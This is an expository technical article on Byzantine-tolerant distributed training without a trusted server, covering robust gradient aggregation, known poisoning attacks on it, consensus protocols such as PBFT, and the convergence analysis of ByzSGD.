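# Byzantine-tolerant machine learning without a trusted server

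## What changes when no server can be trusted?

Byzantine-tolerant machine learning is the study of how to train one model across many computers when some of them are Byzantine, meaning that they may do anything, whether because of a software bug, a hardware defect, corrupted data or an intruder. Most methods guard against bad machines at the edge of the system but assume that the central server works correctly. A smaller body of work drops that assumption. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank or a hospital that trains a model across its branches. An attacker who takes over the central server there can write anything into the final model.

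### Training with one parameter server

A model's parameters are a vector θ of d numbers. Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data. The gradient of the loss points in the direction of steepest increase, so training repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the data, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch.

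Distributed SGD shares out the estimation. One machine, the parameter server, holds θ, and n workers hold data. Each step runs like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to all workers.
2. Worker i computes a gradient $g_t^{(i)}$ on a batch of its own data and sends it back.
3. The server averages the gradients and updates the model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_t^{(i)}$$

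Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Averaging merges the workers' estimates and also speeds up training, because independent errors in the estimates partly cancel. The average of n estimates has 1/n the variance of a single estimate.

### The adversary

The Byzantine fault model predates its use in machine learning. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease considered computer systems in which a broken component gives conflicting information to different parts of the system. They illustrated the problem with generals besieging a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, even though some of them are traitors.

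In the learning version there are n nodes, of which at most f are Byzantine and h = n − f are honest, meaning that they follow the protocol. No honest node knows which of the others are honest. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a single adversary controls all the Byzantine nodes, and calls it "omniscient but not omnipotent". The adversary knows the algorithm and the data, and the 2019 paper also lets it read every gradient and model that crosses the network. It coordinates its nodes perfectly but can act only through them, by having them send arbitrary messages or stay silent. It cannot alter an honest node's message. Nodes also authenticate the source of what they receive, so the adversary cannot get around the bound f by impersonating honest nodes or inventing extra identities.

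Proofs assume an omniscient attacker partly for convenience, since any guarantee that holds against an attacker who sees everything also holds against a weaker one. The assumption is also closer to practice than it looks. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) presents an attack that needs only the data on the corrupted machines, which the attacker uses to estimate what the honest machines are sending.

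The goal of training also changes to minimizing the average loss of the honest nodes alone, because a Byzantine node's data may be fabricated.

### Why averaging fails, and what can replace it

Suppose five workers train a model with a single parameter. Four are honest and report gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.05. If the fifth is Byzantine and sends 100, the average becomes 20.84, and the server takes a step about twenty times too long. If the fifth sends −29.2 instead, the average is exactly −5 and the model moves the wrong way. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights has this weakness, because one Byzantine worker who knows the other inputs can solve a linear equation to produce any output vector it likes.

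The remedy is a different aggregation rule, a function that turns the received vectors into one. Two common rules treat each of the d coordinates separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. Both return 1.1 in the example. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed gradient descent with both rules.

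Minimum-diameter averaging works on whole vectors. Given q received vectors, it measures the diameter of every group of q − f vectors (the largest distance between any two members) and averages the group with the smallest diameter. In the example, it leaves out the 100 and returns 1.05, which equals the honest mean. At least one group consists only of honest vectors, so the chosen group's diameter is no larger than that of the honest vectors. As long as q exceeds 2f, the chosen group also contains an honest vector, and any Byzantine vector in the group must lie within that diameter of it. The drawback is that the number of groups grows quickly, from five for five inputs and f = 1 to about 30 million for 30 inputs and f = 10.

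Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and outputs the vector with the lowest score. The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all the inputs. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median.

An input of 100 is an easy case, though. Suppose the Byzantine worker sends 0.85 instead.

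| Rule | Fifth input 100 | Fifth input 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.84 | 1.01 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 1.05 | 0.9625 |
| Krum (ties go to the first worker) | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Minimum-diameter averaging now keeps the Byzantine 0.85 and discards the honest 1.2, because the range from 0.85 to 1.1 is narrower than the range from 0.9 to 1.2. Its result is further from the honest mean of 1.05 than the plain average is. A robust rule limits the damage, but it can do worse than averaging in a particular case.

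Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, express the ceiling as a coefficient κ. A rule F has coefficient κ if, for every set S of n − f inputs that might be the honest ones,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2 .$$

The squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest inputs. No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), as an example with five inputs shows. Let the inputs be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with f = 1. If the 1 is Byzantine, the honest inputs are all 0 and have no variance, so the rule must return 0. The inputs are the same if the 1 is honest and one of the 0s is Byzantine, so the rule still returns 0. But the honest mean is now 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875. The squared error is 0.0625, which is one third of the variance, matching f/(n − 2f).

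The trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this limit when Byzantine nodes are few. Krum and the two medians do not, since their coefficients κ stay near a constant even as f/n shrinks. Practitioners tend to prefer multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring vectors. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave what they describe as the first proof that multi-Krum is robust. Their proof is the first for κ, but El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, had already proved the weaker property that multi-Krum's output points on average within a fixed angle of the true gradient. For 100 nodes, one of them Byzantine, the new upper bounds on κ are about 5.9 for Krum and 1.3 for multi-Krum.

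### Honest nodes that disagree

The example with four zeros also shows that the problem is hard when nodes hold different data, because an honest node with unusual data looks just like a Byzantine node pretending to have it. Two quantities measure this heterogeneity, both computed from the honest nodes' true gradients at the same parameters. K is the largest distance between any two of those gradients, and ζ² bounds their average squared distance from their mean.

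Heterogeneity leaves an error that no amount of training removes. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*, restate the known lower bound: no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient norm (the usual measure of distance from a solution) below the order of (f/n)ζ². The upper bound of Allouah and colleagues has the same form. After T steps of gradient descent with a robust rule, the squared norm is at most 4κζ² plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. Both results apply to systems with a perfectly reliable server, so this error does not come from removing the server.

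### The standard attacks

Four attacks recur in the experiments:

- Sign flipping: each Byzantine node computes its gradient correctly and sends the negative of it.
- Label flipping: each Byzantine node computes its gradient on wrongly labelled data, with label l turned into 9 − l in a ten-class task.
- "A little is enough": in every coordinate, all Byzantine nodes send the honest mean shifted by z standard deviations, with z small enough to blend in.
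- "Fall of empires": all Byzantine nodes send the honest mean gradient multiplied by a negative number, −ε.

Attacks vary widely in strength. Label flipping is so mild that *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) questions whether it counts as an attack, since flipped labels act as a kind of smoothing that can raise test accuracy. Surviving only label flipping is therefore weak evidence that a method is Byzantine-tolerant.

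"A little is enough" is more serious because it exploits the spread among honest nodes' values. Baruch and colleagues consider a case with 50 workers, 24 of them corrupt. To control the median, the attacker needs a majority of 26, so two honest workers must report values further from the mean than the corrupt ones do. In a normal distribution, two values in fifty lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the attacker places the corrupt values z = 1.75 standard deviations above it. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, corrupting 20% of the workers degraded accuracy by 50%.

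*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduced the attack of the same name. It pointed out that an aggregate can be close to the true gradient and still point the wrong way. Near the end of training the true gradient is almost zero, so even a small error can reverse the direction. In the paper's example, the honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and the Byzantine gradients are −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model takes a step uphill. The attack also broke the median on CIFAR-10 with 12 Byzantine workers out of 25, and Krum with 11. Those numbers are close to the theoretical maximum for each rule, so the experiments show more about how the rules fail at their limits than about how they perform against a few attackers. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) still uses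 the four attacks as a test suite.

### What the server provided for free

The work discussed so far deals with Byzantine workers and assumes a trusted server. A typical example is AggregaThor, a system built on the TensorFlow library (Damaskinos, El-Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019). It tolerates a minority of Byzantine workers at an overhead of 19% or 43%, depending on the strength of the guarantee, and keeps the standard single server. Blanchard and colleagues had made the same assumption in a footnote, where they remarked that classical replication techniques could remove it.

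A trusted server holds the only authoritative model, so every honest worker computes its gradient at the same θ. The server gathers one set of inputs, and because each worker sends only to the server, a Byzantine worker must commit to a single vector per step. The server then applies the aggregation rule once, and all workers continue from the same result.

A Byzantine server can corrupt the model by ignoring the gradients and sending out any parameters its controller chooses. No aggregation rule running on that server can prevent this. The model therefore has to be kept on several machines, which creates two problems that don't arise with a single server.

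One problem is equivocation, where a Byzantine node sends different messages to different recipients in the same round. In the earlier example with four honest gradients, suppose two honest machines, A and B, each keep a copy of the model and apply the trimmed mean. The Byzantine node sends 0.85 to A and 1.25 to B, and both values look ordinary. A computes 1.0 and B computes 1.1. Each result is acceptable, but the two copies of the model no longer match.

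The other is drift, the growth of distance between honest copies during training. With a learning rate of 0.1, the trick just described separates A and B by 0.01 in one step. Repeated for 1,000 steps, it would separate them by 10 if the honest gradients stayed the same and nothing pulled the copies together. On a bowl-shaped loss, the gradients would draw both copies towards the same minimum. But the loss of a neural network has many separate minima, and two copies may head for different ones. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that a gradient from one node is then useless to another.

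Honest nodes' models can drift apart somewhat without harm. Under the usual smoothness assumption, gradients at two models θ and θ′ differ by at most L‖θ − θ′‖ for some constant L, so honest nodes whose models are close together still send each other useful gradients. A protocol therefore has to control the diameter of the honest models, which is the largest distance between any two of them. Reducing the diameter to exactly zero requires consensus, in which all honest nodes settle on the same value, but Xie and colleagues observe that learning doesn't need consensus.

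### Why a node cannot wait for everyone

The difficulty of these problems depends on the network. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time, so a node can wait until the deadline. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) treats any machine that has sent nothing by then as faulty. An asynchronous network has no such bound, so nodes can't tell a slow honest node from a silent Byzantine one. The adversary may even choose which honest messages to delay, provided they eventually arrive.

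In an asynchronous network, a node that waits for all n messages may wait forever, because f nodes may never send anything. It can safely wait for at most n − f messages, counting its own. The number it waits for is its quorum, q. The missing messages may be honest ones, so f of the n − f that arrive may come from Byzantine nodes, which leaves only n − 2f that are certain to be honest. For these to outnumber the Byzantine ones, n − 2f must exceed f, which means n > 3f. With ten nodes and f = 3, a node receives seven messages, at least four of them honest. With nine nodes and the same f, it receives six, and three of them may be Byzantine. In a synchronous network, a node can collect every honest message, so an honest majority requires only n > 2f.

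Quorums also add to drift. Suppose A and B each wait for four messages, and A misses the honest value 1.2 while B misses the honest value 0.9. With the same two Byzantine values as before, A's trimmed mean is 0.95 and B's is 1.15, so the gap between them has doubled.

Partial synchrony lies between the two cases: the network may be unreliable for a while, but not forever. *Partial Synchrony variants* (Abraham, Efron and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition that many modern systems use: a message sent at time t arrives by max(t, GST) + Δ, where Δ is a fixed delay and GST is the time when the network stabilizes.

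### Replicated servers and peers

One of the two ways to arrange the machines without a single trusted server is to replicate the server and keep the workers separate. Every worker sends its gradient to all the servers, and every server sends its model to all the workers. The servers must aggregate the gradients robustly, and the workers must now do the same with the models, since they cannot trust the servers that send them. The servers can run a consensus protocol to behave like one machine, or they can allow small differences between their models, as in ByzSGD, the algorithm from the 2019 paper by El-Mhamdi and colleagues.

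The second arrangement has no server. Each node is a peer that computes gradients and keeps its own copy of the model. Farhadkhani and colleagues describe a step with two phases. In the local phase, each peer updates its model with its own gradient. In the coordination phase, the peers exchange their models and each one aggregates those it receives. Some protocols also exchange gradients. Averaging agreement, a weaker condition than consensus, is enough for this coordination. Papers differ in what they call the two arrangements. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) reserves "distributed" for systems with a master and "decentralized" for those without, but notes that other authors use the words interchangeably or the other way round.

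The choice between replicated servers and peers affects how one counts faults. A replicated system has one limit for servers and another for workers. If it has four servers and tolerates one Byzantine server, an attacker who captures two of them voids the guarantee, however many workers are honest. A peer-to-peer system has a single limit, f, and the guarantee holds whichever f nodes the attacker captures. Peers have another advantage, which is that an honest peer can compare everyone else's vectors with its own. A server that only aggregates gradients has no vector it can rely on, as Allouah and colleagues point out.

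## Can consensus make several servers act as one reliable server?

Computer scientists had a general method for turning several unreliable servers into one reliable one long before anyone tried it on machine learning. The method is called state machine replication, and Schneider (1990) explains it in a tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*. A state machine is a program whose outputs depend only on the sequence of requests it has processed. If several copies of the program, called replicas, start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order, they produce the same outputs.

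A parameter server fits the description. Its state is the model and its requests are gradients. With f now counting Byzantine servers, a replicated training step looks like this:

1. All servers hold the same parameters $\theta_t$. (At the start, they can generate them from a shared random seed.)
2. Each worker sends its gradient to every server.
3. The servers run a consensus protocol to agree on which gradients belong to step t.
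4. Each server applies the same deterministic aggregation rule and the same update.
5. Each server sends out its new model, and a worker accepts a model once f + 1 servers have sent identical copies.

A worker can accept an output once f + 1 servers send matching copies. At most f servers can be Byzantine, so at least one copy comes from an honest server, and all honest servers compute the same output. Schneider places this vote inside the client (here, the worker) because a separate vote-counting machine could also fail and bring down the system.

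If all this works, honest servers never drift apart, and any convergence proof for a trusted server carries over unchanged.

### Agreeing on the inputs

Step 3 is the difficult one. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) gives the best-known protocol for it. One server acts as the primary and the others as backups. The primary gives each request a sequence number and announces it to the backups. Each backup that accepts the announcement tells all the other servers. Once a server holds the announcement and 2f matching messages from different backups, no other honest server can have gathered the same support for a different request with that number. The servers then exchange another round of messages so that the order survives a change of primary. Each server executes the request once it has 2f + 1 matching messages from this round. If the primary stalls, the backups'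 timers run out and the next server takes over as primary.

The protocol needs 3f + 1 servers, partly because the quorum argument from the previous section requires n > 3f. This number also ensures that any two groups of 2f + 1 servers share at least f + 1 members, at least one of them honest. An honest server never backs two different requests for the same place in the order, so two such groups can't back different requests for that place. With four servers and f = 1, two groups of three share at least two members, but with three servers, two groups of two may share only the Byzantine one.

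Schneider's tutorial gives a requirement of only 2f + 1 replicas, but that figure covers the vote on outputs. Agreement on inputs usually raises the requirement to 3f + 1.

### Faulty workers get through

Replication hides faulty servers from the workers, but it doesn't protect against faulty workers. Castro and Liskov point out that a faulty client of a replicated file system can write garbage to a shared file, and the honest replicas will all store it. Given the five gradients from the earlier example, including the Byzantine 100, four honest replicas that took the plain average would all agree on 20.84.

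Castro and Liskov limit the damage with access control, which helps little here because workers must be allowed to send gradients. Schneider's more useful suggestion, made for sensor readings, is to take the median of 2t + 1 readings, of which at most t are faulty, so that the result stays within the range of the honest readings. Doing this for every coordinate of a gradient gives the coordinate-wise median. The replicas therefore still have to run a robust aggregation rule in step 4, and such rules introduce errors when honest workers hold different data.

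Consensus prevents Byzantine workers from equivocating, because all honest servers use the same vector from each worker. But a Byzantine primary can partly choose which gradients to propose. With ten workers, three of them Byzantine, and steps that use seven gradients, it can leave out any three of the honest gradients. This gives the adversary no new power in an asynchronous network, where it can already delay those three messages.

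### The same idea among peers

Peers can also replicate the computation, provided they first agree on everybody's inputs. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, defined the condition they need, interactive consistency. Every honest node must compute exactly the same list, with one entry per node, and each honest node's entry must be its true value. The agreed entry for a Byzantine node may be anything. Pease and colleagues already considered aggregation, in which each honest node applies the same averaging or filtering function to this list and therefore gets exactly the same result.

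The method for four nodes takes two rounds. Suppose A, B and C are honest, with gradients 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and D is Byzantine. D sends 0.8 to A and B but 1.3 to C. If each node applied the trimmed mean after the first round, A would get 0.95 and C would get 1.05. Instead, the nodes use a second round to tell each other what they received. A, B and C now each have three reports of D's value (0.8, 0.8 and 1.3), so each records the majority value of 0.8 and computes 0.95. If D had sent three different values, there would be no majority, and A, B and C would all record a blank. D can lie about A's gradient in the second round, but the two true reports still form a majority.

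The method fails with three nodes. If C tells A one thing and B another, A sees two conflicting reports and can't tell whether B or C is lying. Pease and colleagues proved that n ≥ 3f + 1 is necessary in general, and their algorithm takes f + 1 rounds. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit in a synchronous network, since a node can no longer misreport what another node sent, but a robust aggregation rule still needs an honest majority. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) consider this kind of exact agreement in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* when they extend their bounds from a server to peers.

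### Can the network prevent agreement?

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network if even one node may crash. The result holds without any Byzantine nodes.

The proof concerns nodes that must agree on 0 or 1. A situation is undecided if both outcomes are still possible. At least one starting situation must be undecided. Starting situations can be lined up so that each differs from the next in only one node's input, with one that leads to 0 at one end and one that leads to 1 at the other. If none were undecided, two neighbours in the line would lead to different outcomes. But the node whose input differs might crash before it does anything, and the remaining nodes would then behave identically in both cases and reach the same decision, which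 is a contradiction.

The rest of the proof shows that an adversary can always deliver the oldest waiting message without settling the outcome, if necessary after letting other events happen first. Repeating this keeps the nodes undecided forever, even though every message arrives and no node crashes. Replicated servers, for example, might never agree on whether a slow worker's gradient belongs to step t.

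The theorem only rules out a guarantee of reaching consensus. Fischer and colleagues wrote that it doesn't make such problems unsolvable in practice, and they suggested either making more realistic assumptions about timing or using protocols that finish with probability 1.

The first way is partial synchrony, which Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer introduced in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988). Honest nodes must never decide differently, however badly the network behaves, but they only have to reach a decision if the network eventually settles down. Under these conditions 3f + 1 nodes are necessary and sufficient, and signatures don't lower the number. Castro and Liskov's protocol meets the same two requirements. Its timeout doubles after each failed change of primary until it exceeds the real delays, and because the role rotates, the primary can be Byzantine at most f times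 in a row. A bad network can therefore halt training for a while, but it can't split the model into conflicting versions.

Protocols that depend on deadlines for correctness are more vulnerable to attack. An attacker can slow honest servers until the others exclude them as faulty, and Castro and Liskov consider this generally easier than taking control of an honest server.

Randomness is the other way around the theorem. In *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (Ben-Or, 1983), nodes vote in rounds, and a node that sees too little support for either value tosses a coin to choose its next vote. Eventually enough coins match, so the protocol ends with probability 1 whatever the adversary does with the messages. This can take many rounds, because ten fair coins, for example, all match with probability only 1/512. Ben-Or notes that the expected number of rounds may be exponential, although it is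 constant if f is at most of the order of √n. The Byzantine version also needs n > 5f, while later asynchronous protocols need only n > 3f.

### How much traffic does exact agreement cost?

Castro and Liskov's replicated file system ran only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one. But it worked in blocks of 8 kilobytes, so that figure is no guide to machine learning, where servers handle much larger pieces of data. ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, takes up 44.7 megabytes (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *FWeb3*), and each of its gradients is the same size.

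With ten workers and a single trusted server, each step involves ten uploads and ten downloads. If four servers replace it, one of which may be Byzantine, a naive replicated version needs 40 uploads and 40 downloads per step. It also needs 120 transfers between servers, because each server forwards all ten gradients to the other three so that they can compare them.

Hashes remove most of the extra traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, and finding two different vectors with the same hash is practically impossible. Castro and Liskov's servers agree on the order of requests by exchanging hashes. One server can also send the full result while the others send only its hash, which lets the recipient check the result.

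| Arrangement | Full-size transfers per step | Traffic for ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted server | 20 | 0.89 GB |
| Four servers, everything in full | 200 | 8.94 GB |
| Four servers, agreement on hashes | 50 | 2.24 GB |

The hashes add only about 4 kilobytes for each round in which every server reports on all ten gradients to the other three. The 40 uploads are still needed, because a server can't aggregate a gradient it doesn't have. A Byzantine worker may also send its gradient to only some servers, and the others can't recover it from the hash. Servers should therefore vote for a hash only when they hold the matching gradient. At least f + 1 of any 2f + 1 votes then come from honest servers, and the other servers can fetch the gradient from them.

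El-Mhamdi and colleagues called exact replication impractical because servers would have to exchange gradients and models of several hundred megabytes. Hashes largely overcome this objection, and the researchers' own algorithm also sends every gradient to every server. Delay remains a problem because consensus adds several rounds of messages to every step.

Training among peers requires more communication. Ten peers who send their gradients directly to one another need 90 transfers, or 4 GB per step, before any checking. The original relay algorithm for interactive consistency would be impractical at this scale. With ten peers and f = 3, its fourth and last round alone involves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 relayed vectors, or about 1.35 TB per training step, even if no report passes through the same peer twice.

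### Honest servers that round differently

State machine replication assumes that the same inputs give exactly the same output. Computer arithmetic often breaks this assumption, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next.

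A difference in the last digit would hardly affect learning, but it changes the hash completely. Workers might then never receive the f + 1 identical models they are waiting for, even if all the servers are honest. Rounding can also have large effects with a rule such as Krum, which selects a single gradient. If two gradients have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding error may lead two servers to pick different ones.

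The servers only have to reproduce the aggregation bit for bit, because the workers do the heavy computation and the servers take the resulting gradients as inputs. To get identical results, the servers can sort the gradients by worker number, add them in that order with the same code, and break ties by a fixed rule. Integer arithmetic is another option.

This conflicts with Castro and Liskov's recommendation to run different code and operating systems on different replicas, so that one bug or break-in doesn't disable them all. The more the replicas differ, the harder it is to make them round alike. For values that replicas can't compute identically, such as clock readings, Castro and Liskov have the primary collect 2f + 1 proposed values. The servers agree on that collection, and each one takes, say, the median. To do the same with models, the servers would have to exchange full models again,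 though perhaps only occasionally.

### Committees and ledgers

*Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) describes DFL-C, a design that uses exact agreement among peers. It is meant for settings such as robot swarms, where two machines with different models might classify the same target differently. In each round, every peer trains the shared model on its own data and broadcasts its update through a protocol that prevents equivocation. The peers then vote on which updates to include. With n ≥ 3f + 1, they end up with the same set of at least n − f updates, even in an asynchronous network, and add them to the model weighted by the same trust scores. A peer loses trust if it equivocates or fails to respond, if its update is far from the others, or if its updates change erratically between rounds.

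Li and colleagues tested DFL-C on 4 to 13 nodes with the image classifiers LeNet and ResNet. They describe the time spent on consensus as moderate, and minimal compared with local training. This depends on the peers agreeing only once per round of local training, since agreeing after every gradient would add the same delay to much less work. Under equivocation and label flipping, DFL-C was more accurate than BALANCE, a decentralized method without a common model, and the gap widened when the peers' data differed more. That comparison is weak evidence because label flipping is a mild attack. Against backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave only on a particular sub-task, the two methods did about equally well.

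DFL-C processes messages from trusted peers first to finish sooner. However, an honest peer with unusual data may get a low trust score because its update is far from the others. That update may then count for less or arrive too late to count.

Other designs use a blockchain, a ledger that many machines maintain by consensus, so that they agree on the order of its entries. Public blockchains are far too slow to run the training. Yan and colleagues report that Ethereum handles 25 to 30 transactions per second and adds a block about every 12 seconds. FWeb3, their system for rewarding people who contribute to training, records only commitments and metadata on the ledger and transfers the models separately. Over a wide-area network, they measured overheads of 21.3% for transactions and 3.4% for data transfer. These overheads come mainly from record-keeping. A ledger entry can prove which update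 somebody submitted, but somebody still has to check that the aggregator combined the updates correctly.

A committee can do that checking. *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) describes BlockDFL, in which a small, randomly selected committee votes on each global update with a protocol based on Castro and Liskov's. In *LiteChain* (2025), a committee member sends the new block and the full model to all other members for verification, so traffic grows with committee size.

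Small committees need fewer messages, but unlike a fixed group of servers, they risk including too many Byzantine members by chance. Suppose a fifth of a large population is Byzantine. A committee of seven tolerates two Byzantine members, and a random draw produces three or more about 15% of the time. A committee of 25 tolerates eight, and about 4.7% of draws exceed that limit, or about one round in 21 if the system draws a new committee every round. Nine Byzantine members out of 25 are enough to get two conflicting updates approved.

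## How can replicated servers learn without holding identical models?

Training only requires the honest servers' models to stay close together, not to match exactly. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' ByzSGD algorithm, the servers bring their models closer from time to time by taking medians, without running a consensus protocol.

### The algorithm

There are $n_s$ servers, at most $f_s$ of them Byzantine, and $n_w$ workers, at most $f_w$ of them Byzantine. The honest servers generate the same starting model from a shared seed. In the asynchronous version, a step runs like this:

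1. Every server sends its model to every worker.
2. Each worker waits for $q_s$ models, takes their coordinate-wise median and computes a gradient there on a batch of its own data.
3. Each worker sends its gradient to every server.
4. Each server waits for $q_w$ gradients, combines them by minimum-diameter averaging and updates its model.
5. Every T steps, the servers also send their models to one another. Each server waits until it has $q_s$ models, counting its own, and replaces its model with their median.

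The last item is the gather phase, and the T steps between gathers form the scatter phase. An ordinary step takes two rounds of messages, the same as with a single trusted server, so ByzSGD avoids the delay that consensus adds. With ten workers and five servers, each step involves 50 downloads and 50 uploads, or 4.47 GB for ResNet18. This is about twice what exact replication on four servers needs if the servers agree on hashes. The gather adds only 20 transfers every T steps.

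The quorums must satisfy

$$2f_s+2 \le q_s \le n_s-f_s, \qquad 2f_w+1 \le q_w \le n_w-f_w .$$

The system therefore needs at least $3f_s+2$ servers and $3f_w+1$ workers, so tolerating one Byzantine server and one Byzantine worker requires five servers and four workers. The upper limits are standard for an asynchronous network, and the lower limits guarantee that most of the messages a node uses come from honest nodes.

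Each server needs one more value than a bare honest majority requires, because the median has to bring the servers' models closer together. If a server waits for only three values, it might receive 0 and 1 from honest servers (including itself) and −5 from the Byzantine one. The median is then 0, so a server that already held 0, the lowest honest value, does not move. A fourth value of 2 raises the median to 0.5 and moves that server towards the other honest values.

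ByzSGD combines gradients with minimum-diameter averaging because averaging many gradients reduces their noise. It combines models with the median because, in every coordinate, the median stays within the range of the honest values, so a gather can't widen that range.

### How the median pulls the servers together

In an example with one coordinate of the model, there are five servers, one of them Byzantine, and a quorum of four. The honest servers A, B, C and D hold 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each takes the median of four values, at least three of them honest, by averaging the middle two. The lowest result the adversary can force is 0.5, from the honest values 0, 1 and 2 and a very low Byzantine value. The highest is 2.5, from 1, 2 and 3 and a very high Byzantine value. The diameter of the honest values therefore falls from 3 to 2 at worst. If all four honest values reach every honest server first,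 each computes 1.5 and the diameter drops to zero.

Now suppose A and B hold 0, while C and D hold 3. D's message reaches A and B too late, and A's message reaches C and D too late. The Byzantine server sends 0 to A and B, and 3 to C and D. A and B each take the median of 0, 0, 0 and 3, which is 0. C and D each take the median of 0, 3, 3 and 3, which is 3. All four servers keep the values they started with, and the same deliveries could repeat at every gather.

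The same starting values do converge if the message deliveries are more favorable. If C and D each receive values from both A and B, they have two zeros among their four inputs, so their medians can't exceed 1.5 whatever the Byzantine server sends. The medians of A and B can't exceed 1.5 either, so the diameter at least halves.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore assume that every delivery pattern has a positive probability. A pattern specifies which honest models reach each honest server in time. The proof splits the honest servers into those above and those below the midpoint of a coordinate's range. In at least one pattern, all servers hear enough from the same side, and the range shrinks to three quarters of its width or less. In every other pattern it at least doesn't grow. If ρ is the probability of the least likely pattern, then on average

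$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{after}}] \le \left(1-\frac{\rho}{4}\right)\Delta_{\text{before}},$$

where Δ is the sum of the honest ranges over all coordinates. The proof tracks this sum because the ordinary diameter can grow during a gather even when no coordinate's range does.

ByzSGD needs no limit on message delays, but its proof assumes that no attacker controls which honest messages arrive late. An asynchronous adversary normally has that power. Byzantine servers may still react to the deliveries. Ben-Or's consensus protocol also relies on chance, but its randomness comes from coin tosses by the nodes rather than from message delivery.

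The guaranteed speed is also very low. In the example, each honest server can hear from any two or all three of the others, so there are four possibilities per server and 256 patterns in all. The least likely pattern has a probability of at most 1/256, so the guaranteed average reduction is at most 0.1% per gather. With eight servers, two of them Byzantine, and a quorum of six, there are about 16.8 million patterns. Real gathers probably work far better, since the bound counts only one favourable pattern and many others also help.

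The proof in the 2020 version has a gap because it assumes that the quorum is at most half the number of honest servers. Together with the lower limit on the quorum, this would require $5f_s+4$ servers, or nine to tolerate one Byzantine server. The assumption looks unnecessary. The larger of the two sides always contains at least half of the honest servers, so in some pattern every server gets at least half of its inputs from that side. Each server's median then stays at least a quarter of the range away from the far end, which is sufficient for the proof. Five servers therefore seem to be enough, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues state.

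### How quickly the models separate

Between gathers, the honest servers' models drift apart because their quorums contain different gradients and because Byzantine workers can send different gradients to different servers. Minimum-diameter averaging limits this drift. Let D be the largest distance between any two honest gradients. Each server's aggregate lies within D of some honest gradient, and those honest gradients lie within D of each other, so two servers' aggregates differ by at most 3D.

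For a step that includes a gather, El-Mhamdi and colleagues combine drift and contraction into one bound:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{t+1}] \le \left(1+3d\,\eta_t L-\frac{\rho}{4}\right)\Delta_t + 6d\,\eta_t h_w\sigma' .$$

Here d is the number of parameters, $\eta_t$ the learning rate, L the smoothness constant of the gradients, $h_w$ the number of honest workers, and σ′ a bound on the average error of an honest gradient. The term with L appears because workers at different models compute different gradients, which widens any existing gap between the servers. The last term comes from noise in the gradients. Both terms contain the learning rate, but the contraction term ρ/4 does not, so contraction dominates once the learning rate is small enough, and the gap shrinks towards zero as the learning rate does. The theorem therefore requires a falling learning rate. The rates must also add up to infinity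 while their squares have a finite sum, as with $\eta_t = 1/t$.

However, the gap is only guaranteed to shrink when $3d\eta_t L$ is below ρ/4, which is an extremely strict condition. For five servers and CifarNet, a small image classifier with 1.76 million parameters, $\eta_t L$ would have to be below about $2\times10^{-10}$, but in the experiments it started near $10^{-3}$. The theorem describes what happens eventually and gives no useful estimate for a training run of ordinary length.

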